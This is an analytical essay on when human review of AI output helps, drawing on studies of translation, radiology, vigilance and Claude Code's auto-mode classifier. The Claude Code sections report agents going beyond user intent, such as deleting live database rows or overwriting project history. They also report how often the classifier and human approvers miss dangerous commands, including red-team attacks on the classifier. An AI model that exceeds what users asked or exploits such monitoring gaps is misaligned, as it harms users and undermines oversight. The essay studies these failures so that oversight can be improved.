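In courts and police stations a mistake can do great harm, but much of it falls on a defendant or witness who neither chose the translator nor pays for one. Under the review formula, a public body that counts only its own losses would spend too little on checking. Legal rights and procedures therefore explain why human review lasts there better than the size of the harm does. Agencies halved the rates of the translator who spoke to the Financial Times even though the texts were on legal subjects.

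The Finnish article *Mihin kääntäjiä ja tulkkeja enää tarvitaan tekoälyn aikakaudella?* ("What are translators and interpreters still needed for in the age of AI?") gathered 14 replies from bodies including the police, the defence forces' language centre and the European Commission's translation service. The respondents considered people indispensable and raised concerns about citizens' rights, data security and access to interpreting in exceptional circumstances. Many of them provide language services or represent people who do, so their agreement is not surprising.

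The harm explanation is more plausible for medicine, because a drug company may itself suffer much of the harm from a translation error. One medical translation firm, whose owner 虎嗅网 interviewed, can still charge up to 8,000 yuan for a day of high-end interpreting, and its yearly income has held steady at 600,000–700,000 yuan. But the owner attributes this to confidentiality and the handling of live discussion, so it is weak evidence that humans will keep translating written medical texts.

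In literary translation, taste and the publisher's reputation probably matter most, because a clumsy sentence in a novel harms nobody and no authority has to certify the translation. Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, said in the report by 樊 that no reputable publisher prints raw machine translation. Peng also said it is unclear whether text produced jointly by AI and a person has copyright, which may give publishers another reason for caution. Still, taste does not guarantee that a person will translate a book from scratch. The Guardian's *‘Being Human Helps’* (2026) describes literary translators in Europe moving from creative work to lower-paid post-editing, although AI still has trouble with dialogue and creative context.

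### What a buyer cannot see

The pressure-cooker manufacturer cannot read Czech, so it can compare what agencies charge but cannot tell a careful post-edit from a hurried one. Translators argue that the market therefore cannot be left to decide how much checking is enough. If careful work earns no more than careless work, careful translators have a reason to leave, and the buyer does not notice. Complaints will eventually reveal a dangerous mistake, but they are much less likely to reveal that a manual is tiresome to read or that some customers gave up and bought another brand. The Finnish article ends with the question of why people with no expertise in translation would trust AI where an error could endanger a life.

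Buyers had the same problem when people did all the translating. They relied on reputation and on second linguists, and still can. Some buyers do notice when quality drops. Slator reports that customers often went back to people after AI-only translation failed. But when Bowker and Rodrigues asked translators in Quebec whether clients had come back after a bad experience with AI, the translators gave mixed answers, and many did not know.

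The people who make this argument also have an interest in it. *Competence Framework 2026* (Kocijančič Pokorn, Salmi and colleagues, 2026) calls human knowledge and skills "still the key factors" in good translation, but it is a framework for training translators and does not compare translations. A manufacturer could get better evidence by having an independent linguist read 50 published sentences from each of its manuals without knowing which manuals had been post-edited. If the linguist found more serious errors in the unedited manuals while complaints stayed the same, the translators would be right about what buyers fail to see.

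## When human corrections stop improving the output

Reviewers can also make good work worse. The review formula counts these wrong corrections as a cost, and they matter more as AI improves, because there are more good outputs to spoil. If a wrong correction does as much harm as a missed error, review improves the output only while the AI's error rate is above

f ÷ (d + f),

where d is the detection rate and f the rate of wrong corrections. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and spoils 1% of good outputs stops helping at an error rate of about 1.2%. At an error rate of 0.5%, 10,000 outputs contain 50 errors. The reviewer fixes 40 of them but spoils about 100 good outputs, so 110 bad ones go out instead of 50. Reviewers who learn to leave good outputs alone can keep helping for longer.

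### How a reviewer spoils a good output

The simplest wrong correction overrides a right answer. A claims handler who remembers an old policy limit might cut a correct payment of €900 to €500. Handlers can also make good work worse by rewriting it to their own standard. For example, they might put a clear letter into their own clumsier style, even though each change may look harmless.

Counting shared evidence twice is harder to notice. Suppose one in ten water-damage claims is fraudulent, and an undated invoice is six times as common among fraudulent claims as among honest ones. A claim with an undated invoice then has a 40% chance of being fraudulent. The handler notices the missing date and sees that the software has flagged the claim. If the software flagged it only because of the missing date, the flag adds no new evidence. But a handler who treats the flag as independent evidence multiplies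 the odds by six again and arrives at 80%.

### Better models, the same grades

A second trial by Merali, from December 2025, suggests that people can cancel out large improvements in AI. Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through the online research platform Prolific, after screening out about 90% of applicants. Participants did professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, either without AI or with one of 13 language models in a chat window. Experts with more than five years in the field graded the work out of seven, and a grade of five or more doubled the pay from $15 to $30.

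For tasks that needed only analysis and writing, the experts also graded 109 answers that 11 models had produced alone. These grades rose by about 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, and the best models averaged above 6. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they had. People with AI therefore did better than the weakest models did alone (3.3 to 3.7), but much worse than the strongest.

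The estimated trend for assisted work was −0.03 points per tenfold increase, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. Better models may therefore have helped a little, but probably not by 0.51 points. Grades rose by about 0.38 points for each year later the model was released. However, that calculation treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so it partly measures the benefit of having any model at all.

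Merali concludes that participants lowered the quality of the best models' work towards their own level. The trial did not test this directly, because participants did not start from the AI-only answers. Someone who pasted in half the instructions, or asked for help with one paragraph, never had a draft that deserved a 6. The pay scheme may also have encouraged people to stop early, since a 7 earned no more than a 5. But the average grade was below 5, so many participants missed a bonus that an unedited answer from one of the best models would probably have earned. To find out how much of the loss comes from editing, someone would have to grade the same drafts before and after people edit them.

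The tasks were also much shorter than projects that take days, the participants were recruited online, and the chat window gave the models little access to tools. Newer models have since overtaken all 13. If people kept working the same way, stronger models would widen the gap, but people have less room to use only part of an answer when an agent delivers a finished report. The flat result does not hold for every kind of work, since assisted grades rose with the computing power behind the model in Merali's earlier translation trial.

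### Radiologists who saw the AI's prediction

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how experts combine a machine's answer with their own. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with four different sets of information: the image alone, the image with an AI system's probabilities for various medical conditions, the image with the patient's clinical history, and all three. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. Five experienced chest specialists read all 324 cases, and the study treated their average opinion as the right answer.

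Some of the radiologists read the same patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. This let Agarwal and colleagues see how the AI's prediction changed a radiologist's judgement of the same patient.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though they moved their estimates towards the AI's. Their accuracy improved when the AI was very confident but fell when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure and made confident ones less accurate. Clinical history did improve accuracy, so the radiologists could use information that the AI lacked.

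To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues described each judgement with an equation:

log-odds after seeing the AI's prediction = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds before seeing it.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that the patient has the condition. To estimate them, a perfect reasoner gives a weight of 1 both to their own reading and to whatever new evidence the AI adds. The radiologists gave the AI less weight than their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent of their reading, although both came largely from the same image.

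Giving good advice too little weight wastes some of its value but cannot by itself make a person less accurate, whereas counting the same evidence twice can. When Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should read each case, they assigned most patients to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction.

The standard was agreement with specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. The AI was an academic system from 2019. A newer one that also reads the clinical history might reduce the radiologists' advantage, and it would use more of the same evidence as they do.

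### The average over many experiments

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their 2024 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. The 2024 version covered 370 comparisons, mostly with AI that predated systems such as ChatGPT. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone by 0.23. The combination did worse than the better of the two in decision-making tasks. It did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image.

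The October 2026 version includes only generative AI and almost none of the same studies, but the overall result is similar. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. On average, then, the experiments that tested people, AI and the combination were outside the hybrid period, in which the combination beats both.

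The split between decisions and creation may depend more on who is better at the task than on the kind of task. In the newer experiments, AI was much better than people at decisions and about equal to them at creation. A partner of similar ability has more to add than a much weaker one. Merali's participants mostly wrote and analysed, which is closer to creation, yet they still fell short of the best models once those models were much better than they were.

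The shortfall of 0.35 comes from only 54 experiments with widely varying results, and it shrinks to 0.20 without eight outliers. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of the agents' work. Mistakes by the agents are unlikely to explain the whole result, because there was also a shortfall in the 2024 version, which people compiled.

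### When the reviewer should step aside

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, February 2026) calculates when double counting makes involving a person worse than using the AI alone. In its model, a person and an AI each have a noisy estimate of an unknown quantity, such as the cost of repairing a burst pipe. The precision of an estimate is one divided by its variance, so higher precision means smaller errors. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

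An ideal reviewer knows how much the two estimates share and gives weight only to what is new in the AI's. Such a person always does better than the AI alone. Amin and colleagues compare this with correlation neglect, in which the reviewer knows how accurate each estimate is but treats them as independent. If the person's precision and the precision of what everyone knows beforehand are both 1, and the AI's precision is a, this reviewer's average squared error is

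1 ÷ (2 + a) + 2λa ÷ (2 + a)².

The first term is what the error would be if the estimates were independent, and the second is the error added by overlap. Alone, the AI has an error of 1 ÷ (1 + a) and the person has an error of 0.5. With an overlap of 67%, the results are as follows.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person who ignores overlap, with AI | Ideal person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
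| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.510 | 0.487 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |

A person who ignores overlap does slightly worse with a weak AI's help. At precisions between 0.68 and 1.10, that person and the AI together do better than either alone. Above 1.10, the AI alone does best, even though the person's own results are still improving.

The threshold depends on the overlap. At 45% overlap, the reviewer is worth keeping until the AI's precision reaches about 1.55. At 75% or more, combining the reviewer and the AI is never the best choice, so the AI should take over as soon as it is more accurate than the reviewer.

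Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually wins if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. But in their own account of where the overlap comes from, an AI's precision is limited by the information it can reach. An AI that has used everything in the insurer's files may therefore still be below the threshold, in which case a claims handler who can phone the customer would be worth keeping.

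Even an ideal reviewer adds little once the AI is good. At a precision of 1.3, the reviewer reduces the error by less than 2%, and the model leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time.

### Trusting the AI too much or too little

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, August 2026) gives a different explanation for why better AI may not help. In its model, a worker sets up a project, the AI attempts it, and the worker reviews the result, never making a wrong correction. If the AI fails with probability q and the worker reviews for t hours, the project succeeds with probability 1 − q·e^(−t). A longer review is more likely to fix a failed project but leaves time for fewer projects, and the worker chooses t based on how good the AI seems.

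Suppose the worker has 40 hours, each project takes one hour to set up, and the AI succeeds 20% of the time.

| What the worker believes | Review per project | Projects | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 69 minutes | 18.6 | 12.7 |
| AI succeeds 20% of the time (correct) | 49 minutes | 22.1 | 14.2 |
| AI never succeeds | 69 minutes | 18.6 | 13.9 |
| AI succeeds half the time | none | 40 | 8.0 |

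A worker who underestimates the AI loses almost nothing here, but one who overestimates it does worse than with no AI at all. If workers overestimate the AI enough, a better AI can reduce the number of successes, because they cut their reviews faster than the AI improves. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox. In their model, a failed project loses the worker only time, so a worker can rationally skip review even when the AI fails half the time. An insurer that pays for the AI's errors would want review to continue longer.

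This model cannot produce Merali's result for the strongest AI models, because in it a reviewed project is always at least as likely to succeed as the AI's unreviewed attempt. The result can arise from correlation neglect, or from people never getting the AI's best answer. These explanations also call for different remedies. Telling workers how accurate the AI is would stop them from trusting it too much, but it would not help the reviewer in Amin and colleagues' model, who already knows this and still counts the evidence twice.

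### Ways to restore the human contribution

Good training could help people use AI better. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that many more patients should be assigned to radiologists working with AI if the radiologists combined the evidence correctly. But the radiologists in their study had already received some training. They had read about the AI's accuracy, looked at 50 example cases with its predictions, and passed a comprehension test. Only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. A short course therefore seems not to be enough, though months of practice with feedback might be.

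Another remedy is to train AI to concentrate on information that people are not already using. One of the researchers suggested this in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Amin and colleagues make the same suggestion, and in their model the gain is large. An AI with a precision of 0.9 and no overlap with the person's information reduces the person's error to 0.345. The more accurate AI in the table, with a precision of 1.3, has an error of 0.435 when it works alone. The best AI to work beside a person may therefore be a less accurate one. However, a firm would have to know what its reviewers overlook and keep that knowledge up to date.

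Dividing cases between people and AI avoids the problem of combining their judgements. The 2026 meta-analysis offers some support for this approach, since combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested a division of this kind. People online judged whether statements were true or false, and GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, gave a probability for each. In the first round, the researchers measured how often people were right after seeing each level of AI confidence. They used these figures to design five arrangements and predict how accurate each would be. Their plan for the second round, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*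 (2024), called for 2,000 people to judge eight statements under each arrangement.

In the first round, people overrode correct answers from the AI. When the AI was confident, people who saw its prediction were less accurate than the prediction itself, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. They responded to the AI about as strongly as they should have, unlike the radiologists, who gave it too little weight.

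The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. This beat full automation, but leaving out the prediction made no significant difference. Almost all the benefit came from sending people the right cases, and very little from having people and AI work on the same case. The predicted accuracy of each of the five arrangements was within 1.6 percentage points of the accuracy measured in the second round.

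When people had to make every decision, seeing the AI's probability helped. A simpler display with three levels, such as "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", worked about as well. AI advice could therefore still be useful under a law that requires a human decision, even if the result is less accurate than letting the AI decide some cases alone.

To divide cases safely, a firm has to know when the AI's answers meet its standards, and people have to supply that information. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) treats this as a statistical problem in which experts evaluate AI answers so that the firm can decide which to release and which to pass on. It derives a lower bound on the human effort required, so some expert work remains even when most answers go out unreviewed. The experts may, however, be setting the rule for releasing answers rather than correcting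 individual ones.

The advantage of dividing cases may not last either. In an August 2026 revision of the fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than before, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. They based this estimate on how people had responded to GPT-4o's predictions, without running a new experiment. If the estimate is right, paying people to judge the uncertain statements would make sense only where a wrong answer has very serious consequences.

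## Why reviewers miss errors when most output is right

The review formula uses a fixed detection rate, but the rate can fall as the AI gets better. This can happen because errors become rare, attention fades over a long session, and people defer to the machine. These causes often occur together, but a remedy for one may have no effect on the others.

The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses operators in automated industrial plants. A firm installs a control system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" when the computer processes more information, faster, than a person can, because the operator cannot follow its decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

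### Rare errors

Breast cancer screening is a good place to study rarity because only about 0.3% of mammograms show cancer. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe mixed 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, which raised the share with cancer to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in one sitting.

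The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their ordinary work, but only 12% of the same cancers in the later sitting. In that sitting, all six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work. The comparison is imperfect because one set of readings was real work and the other was an exercise. But people presumably try harder when they believe the patients are real, which should have lowered the miss rate in ordinary work.

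*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes laboratory experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% or more just because targets became rarer. This happens mainly because people demand more evidence before they report a target, though they may also stop looking sooner. Demanding more evidence also tends to reduce false alarms, so in the review formula rarity can lower both the detection rate and the rate of wrong corrections.

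Fewer errors may still get through in total when errors are rarer. At the miss rates from the mammography study, a reviewer checking 10,000 outputs would miss 600 errors if there were 5,000, and 30 if there were 100. But in the second case the reviewer would catch 70% of the errors instead of 88%, for the same effort per output.

Feedback can make reviewers miss even more errors. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues discuss, people missed more rare targets when they learned after each case whether they had been right. After a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers, they come to expect nothing. A programmer whose approvals keep turning out fine may also come to expect no errors.

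### Long sessions

Bainbridge also held that nobody, however motivated, can watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. The claim came from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who in the 1940s had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. They reported fewer of these double jumps after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, note that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

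The decline does not always happen in real work. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed mammograms from more than a million women, read by 360 experts who set their own pace and chose their own breaks. The experts found as many cancers late in a run of 200 women as at the start. Their reading time fell from 74 seconds per woman to 55, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Two experts read many of the batches in opposite orders and both showed the same pattern, so it was not caused by easier cases coming last.

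Rarity and fading attention may be harder to separate than these studies suggest. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering, whereas Caruso and colleagues emphasise a change in how much evidence people demand. If Dewis and colleagues are right, rarity causes some misses by making the work dull.

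### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer, or the absence of a warning from it, in place of one's own judgement. A claims handler might approve a wrong sum because the software proposed it, or skip the invoice because the software raised no flag. Either can happen in the first minute of a shift, and even when errors are common.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and found that complacency, meaning too little checking of an automated system, occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. So a programmer who is busy with something else while an agent works is more likely to check too little than one who only watches the agent.

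*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers who described 936 uses of generative AI. The more confidence they had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. A survey cannot show that confidence made them check less, and some may have been right to trust the AI. People also do not always defer to AI. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight.

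Some people also check less on purpose. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, and accepted low-stakes outputs more readily. This is roughly how people should check according to the review formula. But some kept prompting an agent and approving its actions without thinking about what it had produced, so users can be active without paying attention.

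### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes code and runs commands on a user's computer, for example to install software or delete a folder. By default, it used to ask the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

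Many users had already removed some of the permission prompts. By June 2026, half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, an AI model that blocks a proposed action if it looks dangerous or goes beyond what the user asked for. To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

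The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them stopped the command, so we can work out how often both or neither did.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

By these figures, a person would add little to the classifier. Testers stopped six (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier allowed. If people and the classifier missed commands independently, testers would have stopped about 16. The classifier and testers together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. A person who saw only the commands the classifier flagged might well do better, with fewer to read and more reason to be suspicious.

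Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like fading attention, although people who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start. But fading attention explains only a small part of the failure. Had the testers kept up their early rate, they would still have stopped only about 179 commands. They approved most of the dangerous commands before they had time to tire, which suggests that the cause was the rarity of such commands, deference to the AI, or indifference to a project that was not theirs. A study could isolate deference by showing the same command to two groups and telling only one of them that an AI had proposed it.

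Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because fewer prompts make its product more pleasant to use and let it run longer. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The test is also weak evidence of how careful people are with their own code, where a deleted folder is really gone. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so readers cannot compare their false alarms with the classifier's.

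A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users choose the mode. One engineer Vorwerck interviewed switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure. If others do the same, serious harm would be more common in the manual sessions even if people and the classifier prevented it equally well.

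In Anthropic's earlier, less favorable figures, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, though it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode does not replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and it still advises users to review those changes themselves. That advice makes sense only if people check much more carefully when they know the stakes are high. The interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that they do, but the test did not measure this.

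Outside evidence supports Anthropic's complaint about the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble involving agents and users' files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. A prompt shows a command but not what it will do to the files. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

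From 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. These users are now asked for approval only in exceptional cases. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route, and manual approval prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

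### What an approval rate can show

A 97% approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of commands, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. Real users refuse 30 in 1,000, so most of their refusals must be for other reasons, such as wanting the job done differently.

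The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have become less attentive, or Claude may have proposed fewer commands they disliked. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a paper on reviews of finished code, lists earned trust, workload and habit as possible reasons for rising approval. The test with dangerous commands is therefore much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate.

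*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes other warning signs: reviewers spend less time per decision while approving as often as before, take no longer over complicated actions than simple ones, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are easy to record but can also be misleading. For example, the breast-screening experts cut their reading time by a quarter over a session and found just as many cancers.

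### Plans and prompts

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that a human decision is more useful early, when the user is choosing what the agent should do, than at each step. A plan is easier to judge because it describes the work in ordinary language and the user knows what they want. Plans also come up less often than permission prompts.

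However, 39% is not a detection rate. Users may reject a plan because they changed their minds or because their first instruction was vague, and they may overlook a dangerous step in a plan they like. Hiding dangerous steps in some plans would show how many of those steps users catch.

Approving a plan also doesn't settle what the agent may do when the plan goes wrong. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly counted it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, one user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), which does not clearly permit overwriting the project's history. The user knows what they meant, so asking them about the limits of the task could provide information the classifier lacks.

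### Remedies and their measured effects

Rotation moves people between tasks, or between work with and without AI, to counter fading attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends it but does not measure its effect. Mackworth's results suggest that a change of activity helps, but studies of real work are less encouraging. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of airport baggage screeners in which those who worked for 20 minutes found no more planted threats than those who could work for up to 60. In breast screening, the experts called back more women after a break but found no more cancers, so compulsory rotation there could lead to more needless tests.

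Planting test errors makes errors less rare, with the aim that reviewers will miss fewer of them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with students searching for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment with 32 students, about a quarter of the displays in one block contained a planted letter, and the screen showed its location after the student answered. Detection of the ordinary targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. In another experiment, planting only one of the two letters did not improve detection of the other. A firm that plants faulty payment amounts should therefore not expect its reviewers to get better at spotting misread policy clauses.

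According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many airports already plant pictures of weapons and bombs in X-rays of real bags, so that screeners see threats more often and get feedback. The benefit is less clear elsewhere. In a simulation of breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

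Bainbridge warned against keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors avoid some of this problem if reviewers learn afterwards that the errors were tests. Even if planted errors do not improve detection, the firm can use them to measure it.

Asking reviewers to record their own answer before seeing the AI's is meant to reduce deference. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, hiding the AI's prediction made little difference to accuracy, so delaying it may not help much either. Recording an answer also takes time. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators who had a computer's help still made every decision themselves, and the system performed worse because checking the computer added to their work. Bainbridge also doubted that keeping a log holds an operator's attention, since people can write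 down numbers without noticing what they are. For the same reason, recording an answer would help only if the reviewer had to work it out.

Giving people fewer and larger decisions addresses both the rarity of errors and reviewer fatigue, provided that those decisions are the risky ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows that sending every action to a reviewer who tires can be less safe than sending only some. As a rough estimate from Anthropic's test, if reading fewer prompts kept people at their early rate of catching 17% of the dangerous commands they saw, instead of 5%, they would stop more of them overall as long as the filter passed on at least 30%. But choosing the right cases is not simple, and reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately when they labelled 125 agent actions by risk.

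Bainbridge asked who would notice when an automatic alarm stopped working, and the same question applies to a classifier that approves commands. Nobody can watch the classifier all day to find out, but testers can send it thousands of planted commands, which would tire a human reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier this way. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Those attacks were synthetic, so people still have to search real sessions for dangers that nobody has thought to plant.

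## Software, where checks between automated steps disappear

Auto mode removes most of the approvals between automated actions. A firm might do this even if its reviewers never missed an error, because letting AI do several steps in a row and having a person look only at the result can save time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) calls such a run of steps an AI chain and works out when this arrangement is the cheapest.

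### What a chain costs

In their model, AI attempts the whole chain, a person checks the output of the last step, and AI starts again if the output is wrong. Only the person's time costs anything. If the steps succeed or fail independently of each other, then

expected human time = time to check the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ),

where each q is the probability that AI gets that step right. The probabilities multiply because, as in the O-ring model of production, one bad step spoils the whole product.

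Demirer and colleagues give a three-step example with no setting. Suppose the job is to replace a slow function in a program, and the times are in minutes.

| Step | Person does it | Person checks one AI attempt | AI succeeds | AI with a check, repeated until right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find everything that depends on the function | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Rewrite the function | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
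| Adapt the rest of the program | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

When each step is considered separately, a person is quicker at the first two and AI is quicker at the third. Dividing the work this way takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps and a person checks only the last, the job takes 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. The chain fails about three times in four, so the person checks nearly four attempts on average, but each check takes only four minutes. Most of the time saved comes from the first step, where checking takes as long as doing the work and the person no longer does either.

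Adding a human check after the rewrite would make the job take about a minute longer, even though AI usually gets that step wrong and a person can check it in 3.5 minutes. With repeated attempts, the check would take 12.3 minutes on average, but it would shorten the final check by only 11.2 minutes, from 15.6 to 4.4. In the model, the final check finds the same errors anyway, so an earlier one is worth having only if it saves more time than it takes.

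### How a small gain removes several checks

Suppose AI were much worse at the first step of the example. If it found all the dependencies 37% of the time, it would be cheapest for a person to do the first two steps. At 38%, it would be cheapest for AI to do both, even though it had become no better at the second step, the rewrite. There would be one check after the rewrite and another at the end. Above about 71%, only the check at the end would remain.

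Demirer and colleagues call these points reorganisation thresholds. Between thresholds, better AI makes the existing arrangement a little faster. At a threshold, the firm rearranges the work, and further improvements then bring larger savings because they apply to more steps.

The effect is larger in long jobs. Suppose a job has 100 steps, AI is equally reliable at every step, and a check takes ten minutes wherever it comes. According to the formula, the following arrangements would then take the least time.

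| AI's reliability at each step | Points where a person checks | Expected human time | Chance that a chain is right at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 287 minutes | 35% |
| 95% | 5 | 139 minutes | 36% |
| 98% | 2 | 55 minutes | 36% |
| 99% | 1 | 27 minutes | 37% |

An improvement from 90% to 99% removes nine of the ten checks, though it would look modest on a benchmark. The last column hardly changes because the firm uses each improvement to lengthen the chain, so the person at the end still has to reject almost two results in three. Each result also now contains ten times as many steps that nobody has seen.

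The order of the steps also affects whether AI saves time. Demirer and colleagues describe a job with two steps that suit AI and two that do not. If the two kinds alternate, the fastest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. If the two suitable steps are consecutive, AI does both with a single check, and the job takes 24.2. Much of programming resembles the second case, since an agent can read code, edit it, run the tests and fix what fails entirely on a computer. Finding out what a customer wants is more likely to interrupt a run of automated steps.

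### Evidence from business processes and occupations

Demirer and colleagues tested the model on two sets of data. The first covers 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management, with 13,482 steps that practitioners had recorded in order. The second is O\*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation but not their order, so a language model put them in order. They used Anthropic's data on conversations with its Claude models to find out which tasks AI already does.

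In both sets, the tasks that AI does tend to be next to each other. Runs of such tasks averaged 1.45 tasks in the occupational data and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than when the researchers shuffled the steps at random. Among similar tasks in different occupations, a task was four to six percentage points more likely to involve AI if AI also did the task immediately before it. The increase was about the same if AI did the task immediately after it. Tasks two positions away made no clear difference.

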